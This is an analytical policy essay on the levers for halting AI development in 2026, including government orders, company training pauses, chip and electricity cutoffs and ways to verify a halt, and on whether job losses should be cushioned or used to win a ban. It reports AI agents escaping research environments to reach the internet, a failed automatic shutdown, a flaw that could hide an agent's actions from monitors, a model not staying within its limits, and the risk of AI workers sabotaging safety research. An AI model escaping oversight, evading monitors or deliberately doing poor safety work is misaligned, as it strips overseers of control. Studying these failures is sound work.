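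Timing is another obstacle. Weinberg points out that strikes over automation in Hollywood, car plants and ports happened too far apart in time to become one movement. This could keep happening if AI reaches different industries in different years. Lorry drivers, for example, might be ready to strike only after translators had given up. China is a further problem because it allows no unions independent of the state. Its workers couldn't openly join a campaign that the government opposed, and its companies could continue the research that others had stopped.

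Unions can coordinate more easily by copying one another's terms. Samsung's union based its claim partly on a profit-sharing deal at the rival firm SK Hynix, and the Lisbon alliance wants to repeat the American dockworkers' success. Governments could help by giving weaker groups of workers similar rights. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff about it. It also proposes putting workers on company boards and creating a shared fund for training and representation for all workers. Rights like these could outlast the strike power that helped win them, but they would mainly govern how firms use AI.

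## What could governments, AI companies and chip suppliers stop?

Strikes have limited how some firms use AI, but governments and AI companies can stop the AI systems themselves. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models the same day, and OpenAI twice suspended much of its training later in the year. Most of these halts lasted less than three weeks. Each affected only one company, and nobody has yet stopped AI development across the industry.

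### How the US government stopped two models

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

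The Commerce Department used export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

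The government was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. The government can therefore sometimes get a company to limit a model's release just by asking, at least when a rival has recently lost access to its own product.

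Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was disproportionate. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). This objection also suggests how much the government could stop, because if no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, officials could find similar grounds for restricting any model.

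The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to separate its customers by nationality. A company that could do so might keep serving most of its home market. Courts might also decide that export controls don't cover this kind of access, a question that Anthropic's negotiations with the government did not settle.

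Switching off two Anthropic models was fairly easy for the government because customers could use another Anthropic model or go to a competitor. Switching off all the leading models would be much harder. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Smaller firms are especially exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. If hospitals, banks and the army also came to depend on them, the government might be unwilling to order a shutdown even if it still had the legal power to do so.

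### Powers that governments have or want

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited than export controls, because the Act deals directly with the risks of powerful models and doesn't depend on who the customer is. But they would probably be slower, because the Commission would normally gather evidence and talk to the company before ordering a withdrawal, which could take weeks or months. After a withdrawal, European firms would lose a tool that their foreign competitors still had, and the company could keep training its next model in America.

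The US Congress is considering a bill that would give the government a more direct power. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules.

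The bill has a large gap because it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. It would also not cover a system that a company used only for its own research, even though that system could bring the point of no return closer before the public noticed anything.

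A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its latest funding round, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. A company that thought it was a few months from an unbeatable lead might pay the fine rather than comply.

Prison would be harder for companies to treat as a business expense than fines. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that carries sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) until a federal review process was running.

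Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would require companies to disclose work in which AI helps build new AI, with outside audits. These disclosures and audits would address the kind of danger that the Kill Switch Act misses.

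Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. The Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, but it was still in committee in late November.

The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord creates no legal power to stop anything. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a new dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could save time in an emergency because each government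 would know whom to call, but neither can use it to stop the other's AI training.

State and local governments control land and connections to the grid. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, and in November voters in many places approved limits on building them. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures passing out of roughly 45, a less sweeping result than Talking Points Memo reported. These measures can stop a new project at once, though the area loses some construction jobs and tax revenue. They don't affect data centres that are already running, and a company can often build in another state or generate its own power.

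### What AI companies stopped in 2026

The AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, mostly because AI agents had got into computer systems without permission. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

| Halt | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
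| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in mid-November |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

None of these was a complete halt. During the summer pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models also took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them for the monitored work.

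In principle, OpenAI can stop a single run quickly. Under its August rules, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the model seems to have broken through an important security barrier, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the September incident, an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

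OpenAI ended the September pause after fixing the faults it had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the new flaws that had let them reach the internet. But outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

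These pauses show that a company will stop for a few weeks when it has a security problem that its engineers know how to fix. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it couldn't find a solution. The closest test so far is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release after the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cited this decision as an example of how the company paces its development. A company that holds back a release loses sales, but it can still use the model internally or train a successor.

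### Would they stop for longer?

How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on how far ahead it is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that when AI starts to automate much of AI research, the leading companies will be within a month of one another. OpenAI's summer and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had stopped all its work for that long while its rivals carried on, it would have lost most of a one-month lead, and a six-month pause would have put it well behind.

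Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 for much the same reason. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer called this "The end of voluntary pauses", but within about six months both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused some of their training. Both companies were therefore more cautious than Anthropic's new policy required. This caution can't be relied on to continue, because a short pause after an embarrassing incident sets a company back much less than a long one during a close race.

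Employees have some power too. OpenAI's August rules call for its safety, security and research teams to pause a suspicious run unless they can clear it, so a few people on duty can stop an expensive experiment. Staff have also tried persuasion, as in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter puts little pressure on a company unless the people behind it are prepared to stop work or resign, and that threat works only while the company still needs them. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The people who can now stop a run might then depend on one AI's reports to learn that another had misbehaved.

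### Using AI to make AI safe

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI systems more and more in their safety work. This, rather than a long pause, is their main plan for the most dangerous period. Once AI could do most AI research, a company would move many of its AI systems from building better models to safety work. Some could look for signs that a model was deceiving its users, and others could repair weaknesses in power grids or develop defences against engineered diseases.

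Cotra thinks the basic idea is sound. Police can use cars, for example, even though criminals can too. But the plan only works if there is a period when AI can transform safety research but is not yet powerful enough to escape control, and if people notice when that period begins. She thinks it would need to last at least six months to a year. According to Wiblin, who interviewed her, she thinks the whole interval between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence could be a year or less.

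The plan could also fail if AI became very good at AI research but stayed poor at everything else. If the AI workers had dangerous goals, they might do bad safety work on purpose. People could check all of it, but that would slow the research, and checking too little might give a dangerous system the chance to act on its goals.

Cotra thinks it more likely that the companies won't put enough effort into safety. When she gave the interview in October 2025, none had said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety work. She guessed that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable AI workers might assign only 100 of them (0.1%) to it. That could still be more safety researchers than the company had ever had, but the other 99,900 would be producing new models whose risks those 100 would have to address.

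OpenAI's announcements since then are only partly reassuring. When it moved its work into more secure environments in August, it put safety and alignment projects first, but that doesn't show what share of the workforce they would get. The 20% that it spends on monitoring doesn't show this either, because monitoring covers what current models do, and Cotra's question is how much research would go into controlling later ones.

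A law could set a minimum share for safety research, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research, even though some of that work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes it a better product. Few regulators have the technical knowledge to decide this. An agreement between companies to spend half their computing power on safety might break competition law. Cotra would at least like companies to report how much human and AI labour goes to safety, and to raise the amount steadily so that they don't have to reorganise in a crisis.

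This plan is compatible with slowing down. Cotra would like the transition from automated research to vastly superhuman AI to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. She prefers a gradual advance to a complete stop followed by a sudden restart. Companies could move labour in stages away from making AI more powerful, and their existing AI systems could do safety work in the extra time.

### Cutting off chips and electricity

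AI companies depend on a supply chain with very few suppliers at some stages. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory the chips need. A long stoppage at any of these companies would hold back the whole industry.

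How soon a cutoff took effect would depend on which supplier stopped. If TSMC stopped production, new AI chips would run out within months, once customers had used up the chips already in progress. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it had, so the cutoff would at first mainly delay new factories. A memory shortage would have a faster effect because chip makers couldn't finish their products without memory.

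These companies would lose enormous sums by stopping, so they are unlikely to do it unless governments make them. The United States has used chip controls this way against China, though not very consistently. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries.

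Enforcement can be slow even when officials are suspicious. The Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce didn't put the company on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026.

If governments, AI companies or chip suppliers stopped the supply of new chips, the chips already installed would keep running. If each chip lasts five years, a steady stock would lose a fifth of its chips each year. The actual stock would shrink more slowly at first, because the AI industry has been growing fast and most of its chips are young. The table compares a steady stock with one in which chip production had doubled every year before the halt. The last column assumes, for illustration, that better software doubles the work each chip can do every year.

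| Years after the halt | Chips left, steady stock | Chips left, after rapid growth | AI work possible, after rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 194% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 361% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% | 619% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 826% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chips don't all fail after exactly five years, and software would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Even so, if chip production stopped, AI capacity could stay above its level at the time of the halt for several years. A halt would delay AI control of production, which would require a great deal of new hardware, much more effectively than it would delay a point of no return that needed only one dangerous model.

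Cutting the electricity would stop the installed chips almost at once, except those with backup generators. A government could order a grid operator to disconnect a data centre, and the consequences would depend on what was running there. Companies that build their own power stations would be harder to cut off, although a government could still send the police or stop fuel deliveries. AI also runs on phones and laptops, as Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro. Small systems on those devices and copies in other countries would survive.

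### Could countries verify a halt?

The United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped. They could start by counting the most advanced chips, which few factories make, and then check where those chips were. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify the location of their chips. Inspectors could compare a site's declared chips with its electricity use, and employees could report cheating.

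Inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. To distinguish this training from serving customers, inspectors might need access to the software and records that companies most want to keep secret. METR and Redwood Research hadn't been able to confirm all of OpenAI's repairs, even with the company's cooperation. Chinese and American inspectors would presumably get less help in each other's laboratories.

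A complete shutdown would be easier to verify, because a data centre that uses almost no electricity can't be doing much computing. But it would end every useful service that ran there, so countries that wanted to keep them would have to accept a halt that was harder to verify.

The 10^25 limit in the Sanders and Casar bill shows how small a hidden project could be. The number of chips and days it needs is given by

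chips × days = operations ÷ operations per chip per day

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take about 290,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for about 290 days or 10,000 chips for 29. If 1% of the 880,000 chips approved for China had gone missing, and each was as fast as an H100, they could have reached the limit in about 33 days.

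A thousand of these chips need only about 1.4 megawatts with cooling, far less than a large AI data centre, so they might go unnoticed in an ordinary industrial building. But a model trained with 10^25 operations isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice as many. The greater difficulty is that better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would bring smaller groups of chips under the agreement and give inspectors more places to search.

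### Who can stop what

| Actor | Lever | Used in 2026? | Speed | When the lever fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Export controls on access to a model | Yes, for 18 days | Hours | Essential services can't do without the model, or courts reject the controls |
| European Commission | Withdrawal of a model from the EU market | Legal power since August | Probably weeks or months | The danger comes from a model that companies don't offer in Europe |
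| US Congress | Shutdown orders under the proposed Kill Switch Act | No, still a bill | Rules due 90 days after enactment | The bill fails, or the system is still in testing |
| States and cities | Limits on building and grid connections | Yes | Immediate for new sites | Companies build elsewhere or already have enough capacity |
| AI companies | Pausing training or holding back a model | Yes, mostly for a few weeks | Hours | A rival is close behind, or the shutdown system doesn't work |
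| AI company staff | Pausing a suspicious run, or refusing to work | Rules for pausing runs since August | About an hour under OpenAI's rules | AI does the research and the monitoring |
| Chip suppliers and their governments | Withholding chips, machines or memory | Yes, against China | Months to years | Installed chips are enough, or buyers find another supplier |
| Electricity suppliers and their governments | Disconnecting data centres | Only for new connections, in Texas | Minutes to days | Data centres make their own power, or people depend on what they run |
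| United States and China together | A halt that both can verify | No, only talks | Probably years | Either side can hide enough chips to matter |

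## Should the disruption be cushioned, slowed or used to win a ban?

If many people lose their jobs to AI while humans can still change course, governments could pay them, slow the losses, or do neither. Campaigners could also use public anger to win a ban on advanced AI research. These aims may conflict, because relief could reduce the anger that campaigners would need.

### Using accidents to win a ban

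The idea of using AI's harms to win a ban was first applied to accidents. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Progress could stall, governments could ban the research, powerful AI could not aim to destroy humanity, or people could reliably catch and disable any system that did. For a ban, decision-makers would have to believe that AI was extremely dangerous, decide that the danger outweighed the benefits, and coordinate with their rivals. An accident might persuade them of the danger. It could also help them coordinate, because the ability that caused it would be an obvious thing to ban.

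They illustrate the problem with a story. In 2030, an AI system tries to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, there is no disaster to warn people, and nobody stops AI development. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how far this reasoning could go:

expected lives saved by an accident = rise in the chance of a ban × fall in extinction risk under a ban × world population

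Suppose an accident killed 100,000 people and raised the chance of a lasting ban by one percentage point, and the ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The higher chance of a ban would save 8 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion). But nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a percentage point, and the population is so large that even tiny probabilities would make the accident look worthwhile, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that the size of the effect is hard to estimate, and that preventing any one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban.

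Most accidents probably wouldn't lead to a ban. The accident would probably have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. Size alone doesn't determine the response. The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody but made American reactors harder to build, while air pollution kills about 7 million people a year without a general ban on its causes. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, AI was clearly the cause, but OpenAI found faults it could fix and resumed training.

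Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is acceptable for campaigners to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they only want people to work hard for a ban once an accident has happened, and that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them.

This defends a campaigner who responds to an accident, but in their original paper they go further. They suggest that people who take the idea seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over requiring a licence before release, and they note that making companies pay prevents fewer accidents. A campaigner who opposed licensing for that reason would be choosing a policy partly because it allowed more harm.

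### Using job losses instead

Sterri and Skjelbred keep the idea of using harm to win a ban but replace accidents with unemployment. Their argument for automation leveraging has five steps:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs.
2. The losses make workers angry enough to organise in many countries.
3. These workers demand a ban on frontier AI research.
4. Governments agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it.
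5. A ban that stops AI from taking more jobs also stops it from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.

The first step relies on ordinary economics, in that people need time to find vacancies, and more time to retrain if their old skills are no longer in demand. For the second step, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. They also expect unions to reach far more people than AI safety groups can, and think employers' organisations and small businesses might join if AI threatened them too.

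The fifth step needs more support than Sterri and Skjelbred give it. An AI system that was very good at hacking or weapons research might threaten few jobs, so a movement concerned with employment might not oppose it. The movement could also stop research into making AI safe. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this second danger, and hope that unions would distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable. Cotra thinks even regulators would find that difficult. Stopping safety research would be a serious mistake, because the ban Sterri and Skjelbred want could be a temporary moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe, and they would prefer reliably safe advanced AI to a blanket ban.

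The plan also depends on speed, because they think gradual losses wouldn't unite workers. They therefore suggest that campaigners might support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as job protection, a tax on firms' use of AI, or even a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They compare this with the old socialist question of whether to oppose reforms that improve workers' lives but make revolution less likely.

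Faster automation could also make a ban harder to impose. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI becomes harder to remove as more firms use it, and they don't know whether this would outweigh the stronger public support. If an insurer had dismissed its claims staff and thrown away their manuals, its former employees might be furious, but the insurer couldn't quickly manage without AI. A ban on new research could reduce this problem by leaving existing systems running, but every firm that was counting on the next model would still oppose it.

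### May campaigners allow the harm?

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that their strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but consider it better than leveraging accidents. Most people think a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives the workers proper notice, largely because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

This may be enough to defend a campaigner who does nothing to stop automation, but it is a much weaker defence of one who opposes unemployment benefits. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine loses nothing if she finds a better job the next day, but the campaigner's plan works less well if she does. Automation is also supposed to be acceptable because people eventually share the gains, whereas the campaigner wants to stop AI before most of those gains arrive.

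If the plan saved humanity, that might justify a lot of temporary hardship. But its supporters would have to show both that a ban was reasonably likely and that it couldn't be won while people received help.

Campaigners would also have trouble keeping workers' trust. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that people who have done nothing to prevent automation will struggle to organise an uprising against it. They say some people in the AI safety community would need to speed up automation while others built a coalition with labour organisations. Public discovery of this plan would defeat its purpose, and they leave open whether it could be kept secret. The idea is already published in a philosophy journal, so an AI company's lobbyists can quote it whenever a safety group approaches a union.

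### What would angry workers demand?

Workers who lose their jobs may not want a research ban. In the disputes of 2023 to 2026, workers won retraining, a share of profits and limits on how AI is used, but no limits on AI development. Free Systems predicts that a real wave of job losses would lead to demands for moratoria on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, far heavier taxes, and intervention against the largest AI companies. Some of these measures could slow research by leaving companies with less money for it, but none would stop it.

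Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though it usually causes a delay. The closest case they offer is New Jersey, where a law they trace to fears about automation still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol. That law restricts only the use of self-service pumps in one state, and it did not stop anyone from developing better ones.

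They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders. If European workers won a ban on AI development there, companies in America and China could continue, and their countries might grow faster as a result. Sterri and Skjelbred reply in effect that unrest could spread without workers everywhere losing their jobs at the same time, because those in countries that automated later could see what was coming. Such a warning might help workers in democracies, but Chinese workers have no independent unions through which to act on it.

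There is some evidence that politicians can connect the two causes. Bernie Sanders, a senator long allied with the labour movement, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. But a government facing mass strikes would probably find it easier to pay the strikers than to negotiate a treaty with China, and many strikers would need the money for rent.

### Income support and wealth funds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to compensate people. OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 that drew more than 400 responses by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the proposals include a public wealth fund that pays citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. OpenAI also wants safety-net programmes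 that respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

Anthropic began more cautiously, offering ideas that "merit further study" in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had recommendations for three levels of disruption, with unemployment at 5%, 10% or an unspecified "unprecedented" rate.

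Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that at 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment insurance, along with help for particular industries and basic needs. At the unprecedented level, the government might need a basic income, a wealth fund or some way to give people shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax.

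A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. The payment is easy to calculate:

yearly payment per adult = size of fund × share paid out each year ÷ number of adults

Suppose a fund owned 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic's valuation in its latest funding round. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each of about 270 million American adults would receive roughly $15. To pay each adult $12,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $81 trillion in assets. A fund might reach that size if AI companies came to dominate the economy, but by then their shares would be very expensive. A government that wants to rely on a fund late in the window therefore has good reason to start buying early, even though the first payments would be trivial.

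Free Systems doubts that AI companies can design a lasting settlement. It argues that the powerful usually concede such settlements under pressure, as Roosevelt did during the New Deal. People who lose their jobs may treat the companies' proposals as an opening offer and demand much more. This seems right about the politics, but people could accept a good policy even if they distrusted whoever proposed it. They would have more reason to worry that a later government could cancel it. A legal right to shares is harder to take away than a payment that depends on each year's budget, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might take the shares too.

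### A trigger worked through

Free Systems would rather have AI companies concentrate on measuring job losses and promise help that begins only if the losses reach a certain level. This appeals because people needn't agree on how bad the losses will get. A company that expects few losses should also expect the promise to cost it little.

*Policy Analysis*, a critical web commentary, says OpenAI's proposed safety net would also switch on at preset levels of displacement, but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify who would define the measures.

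As an example, suppose Congress passed a law with these terms:

- **Indicator:** the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months.
- **Threshold:** 5%, the lowest of Anthropic's three levels.
- **Response:** larger unemployment benefits that last six months longer, paid for from general taxation.

In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0%, or about 6.8 million people in a labour force of 170.5 million. The table shows how the trigger would handle four invented cases.

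| What happens | Unemployment rate | Do benefits rise? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates 3 million jobs, and everyone affected looks for another | 5.8% | Yes | None |
| AI eliminates 3 million jobs, and half of those affected stop looking | 4.9% | No | Misses the job losses |
| High interest rates eliminate 3 million jobs | 5.8% | Yes | AI isn't the cause |
| Firms stop hiring beginners, who take shop jobs instead | 4.0% | No | Misses the lost careers |

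The error in the third row does little harm, because someone who lost her job to high interest rates needs the money as much as someone who lost hers to AI. A trigger for general relief therefore doesn't need to identify the cause of unemployment, which avoids the measurement problem that Free Systems raises. The cause matters only if the response targets AI, for example through a tax on AI companies.

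Such a tax might apply only if employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had also fallen five percentage points further behind other occupations within a year. Among workers aged 22 to 25, this gap grew by about four points in the year to June 2026, enough to meet a three-point threshold but not a five-point one. If remote work explains part of that gap, a tax with the lower threshold might have charged AI companies for the effects of people working from home.

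The law could catch the second case by using the share of adults who have a job, which would fall from 59.3% to 58.2%. But that share also falls as the population ages, so the share among people between 22 and 54 would be a better measure. Neither measure would catch the fourth case, since a graduate who works in a shop still counts as employed. Data on how firms use AI might help, but AI companies hold much of that data and would have a reason to make displacement look small if a tax depended on it.

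The trigger would probably work much faster than Congress could pass a law from scratch. If unemployment rose by 0.2 points a month, it would reach 5% in the fifth month, its three-month average would reach 5% in the sixth, and the figures would come out in the seventh.

But paying benefits quickly wouldn't make a dangerous AI system easier to control. Governments would also need a rule tied to AI research, such as a compulsory outside audit once AI led half of a company's research. Anthropic's estimate of that share for August 2026 was 26%. A company could avoid the audit by defining "led" more strictly, so someone outside the company would have to measure the share.

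### The economists' statement

In July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a joint appeal to prepare for AI's economic effects. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it at its release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

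They warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Krugman and Cowen could presumably both sign because the request doesn't specify which ones.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Free Systems gives more weight to the risk of acting on a bad forecast, and notes that educated people in the 1960s were sure overpopulation would be the great problem of the age. But it also calls for researchers to draft and test policies years before anyone needs them, which brings it closer to Korinek's position. A bill that has already been through hearings could save a year or more in a crisis. If the statement leads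 to such bills, it will have helped people use the window, but so far it is mainly evidence that many economists are worried.

Some signatories also want to change what AI companies build. Brynjolfsson wants AI that complements people instead of imitating them, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu wants to redirect AI for the benefit of workers. Firms would then need their workers for longer, so workers would keep some bargaining power from the threat of strikes, which income support alone can't give them. But an AI company can probably charge more for a system that replaces an employee than for one that helps her, so governments would have to change the incentives through taxes, subsidies or their own purchases.

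### Slowing deployment

Governments could also slow the replacement of people by AI. Amodei has proposed incentives for firms to keep their staff, and Anthropic says that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, policymakers should consider encouraging firms to displace workers gradually.

Slowing deployment without slowing research could leave people with less time to act. In the earlier example with one usable year, governments need two years to respond. The table shows how a two-year delay would change that example, depending on what is delayed.

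| What slows down | Visible disruption | Point of no return | AI control | Window (years) | Usable time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | 8 | 1 |
| Deployment, when the danger comes from a new model | 2030 | 2031 | 2038 | 8 | −1 |
| Deployment, when the danger comes from dependence on AI | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 | 8 | 1 |
| Research only | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | 10 | 3 |

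In the second row, the public notices the disruption two years later, but the dangerous model arrives on schedule. In the third, the point of no return comes when society can no longer manage without AI, so slower deployment delays that point too. People would have two more years to prepare, but the extra time would help only if they used it before the disruption was visible. Slowing research is the only option in the table that adds usable time, although in practice it would probably delay some of the visible disruption too.

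Sterri and Skjelbred oppose a ban on deployment for a related reason. They expect it to have weak public support and to let research continue. When the ban ended, firms would adopt much stronger systems all at once, which would be more dangerous and eliminate more jobs than gradual adoption. This is a good argument against a complete ban that might collapse, but it is less convincing against a tax on replacing workers or a longer notice period, because firms would still adopt AI, more slowly, and people could learn from the results.

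### Would relief weaken the pressure for a ban?

The options differ in how they affect the window, how well they use it, and how much pressure they leave on governments.

| Option | Effect on the window | How it could use the time better | Effect on pressure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident leveraging | Longer if it wins a ban | Campaigners have a ban drafted before an accident | Raises it after an accident |
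| Automation leveraging | Probably shorter unless it wins a ban | Workers demand limits on research | Raises it, if people don't give up |
| Income support and wealth funds | Little direct effect | People gain rights that are hard to cancel | Probably lowers it |
| Automatic relief | Little direct effect | Help arrives within months | Probably lowers it |
| The economists' statement | Longer if AI comes to assist workers | Governments prepare laws in advance | Raises it slightly |
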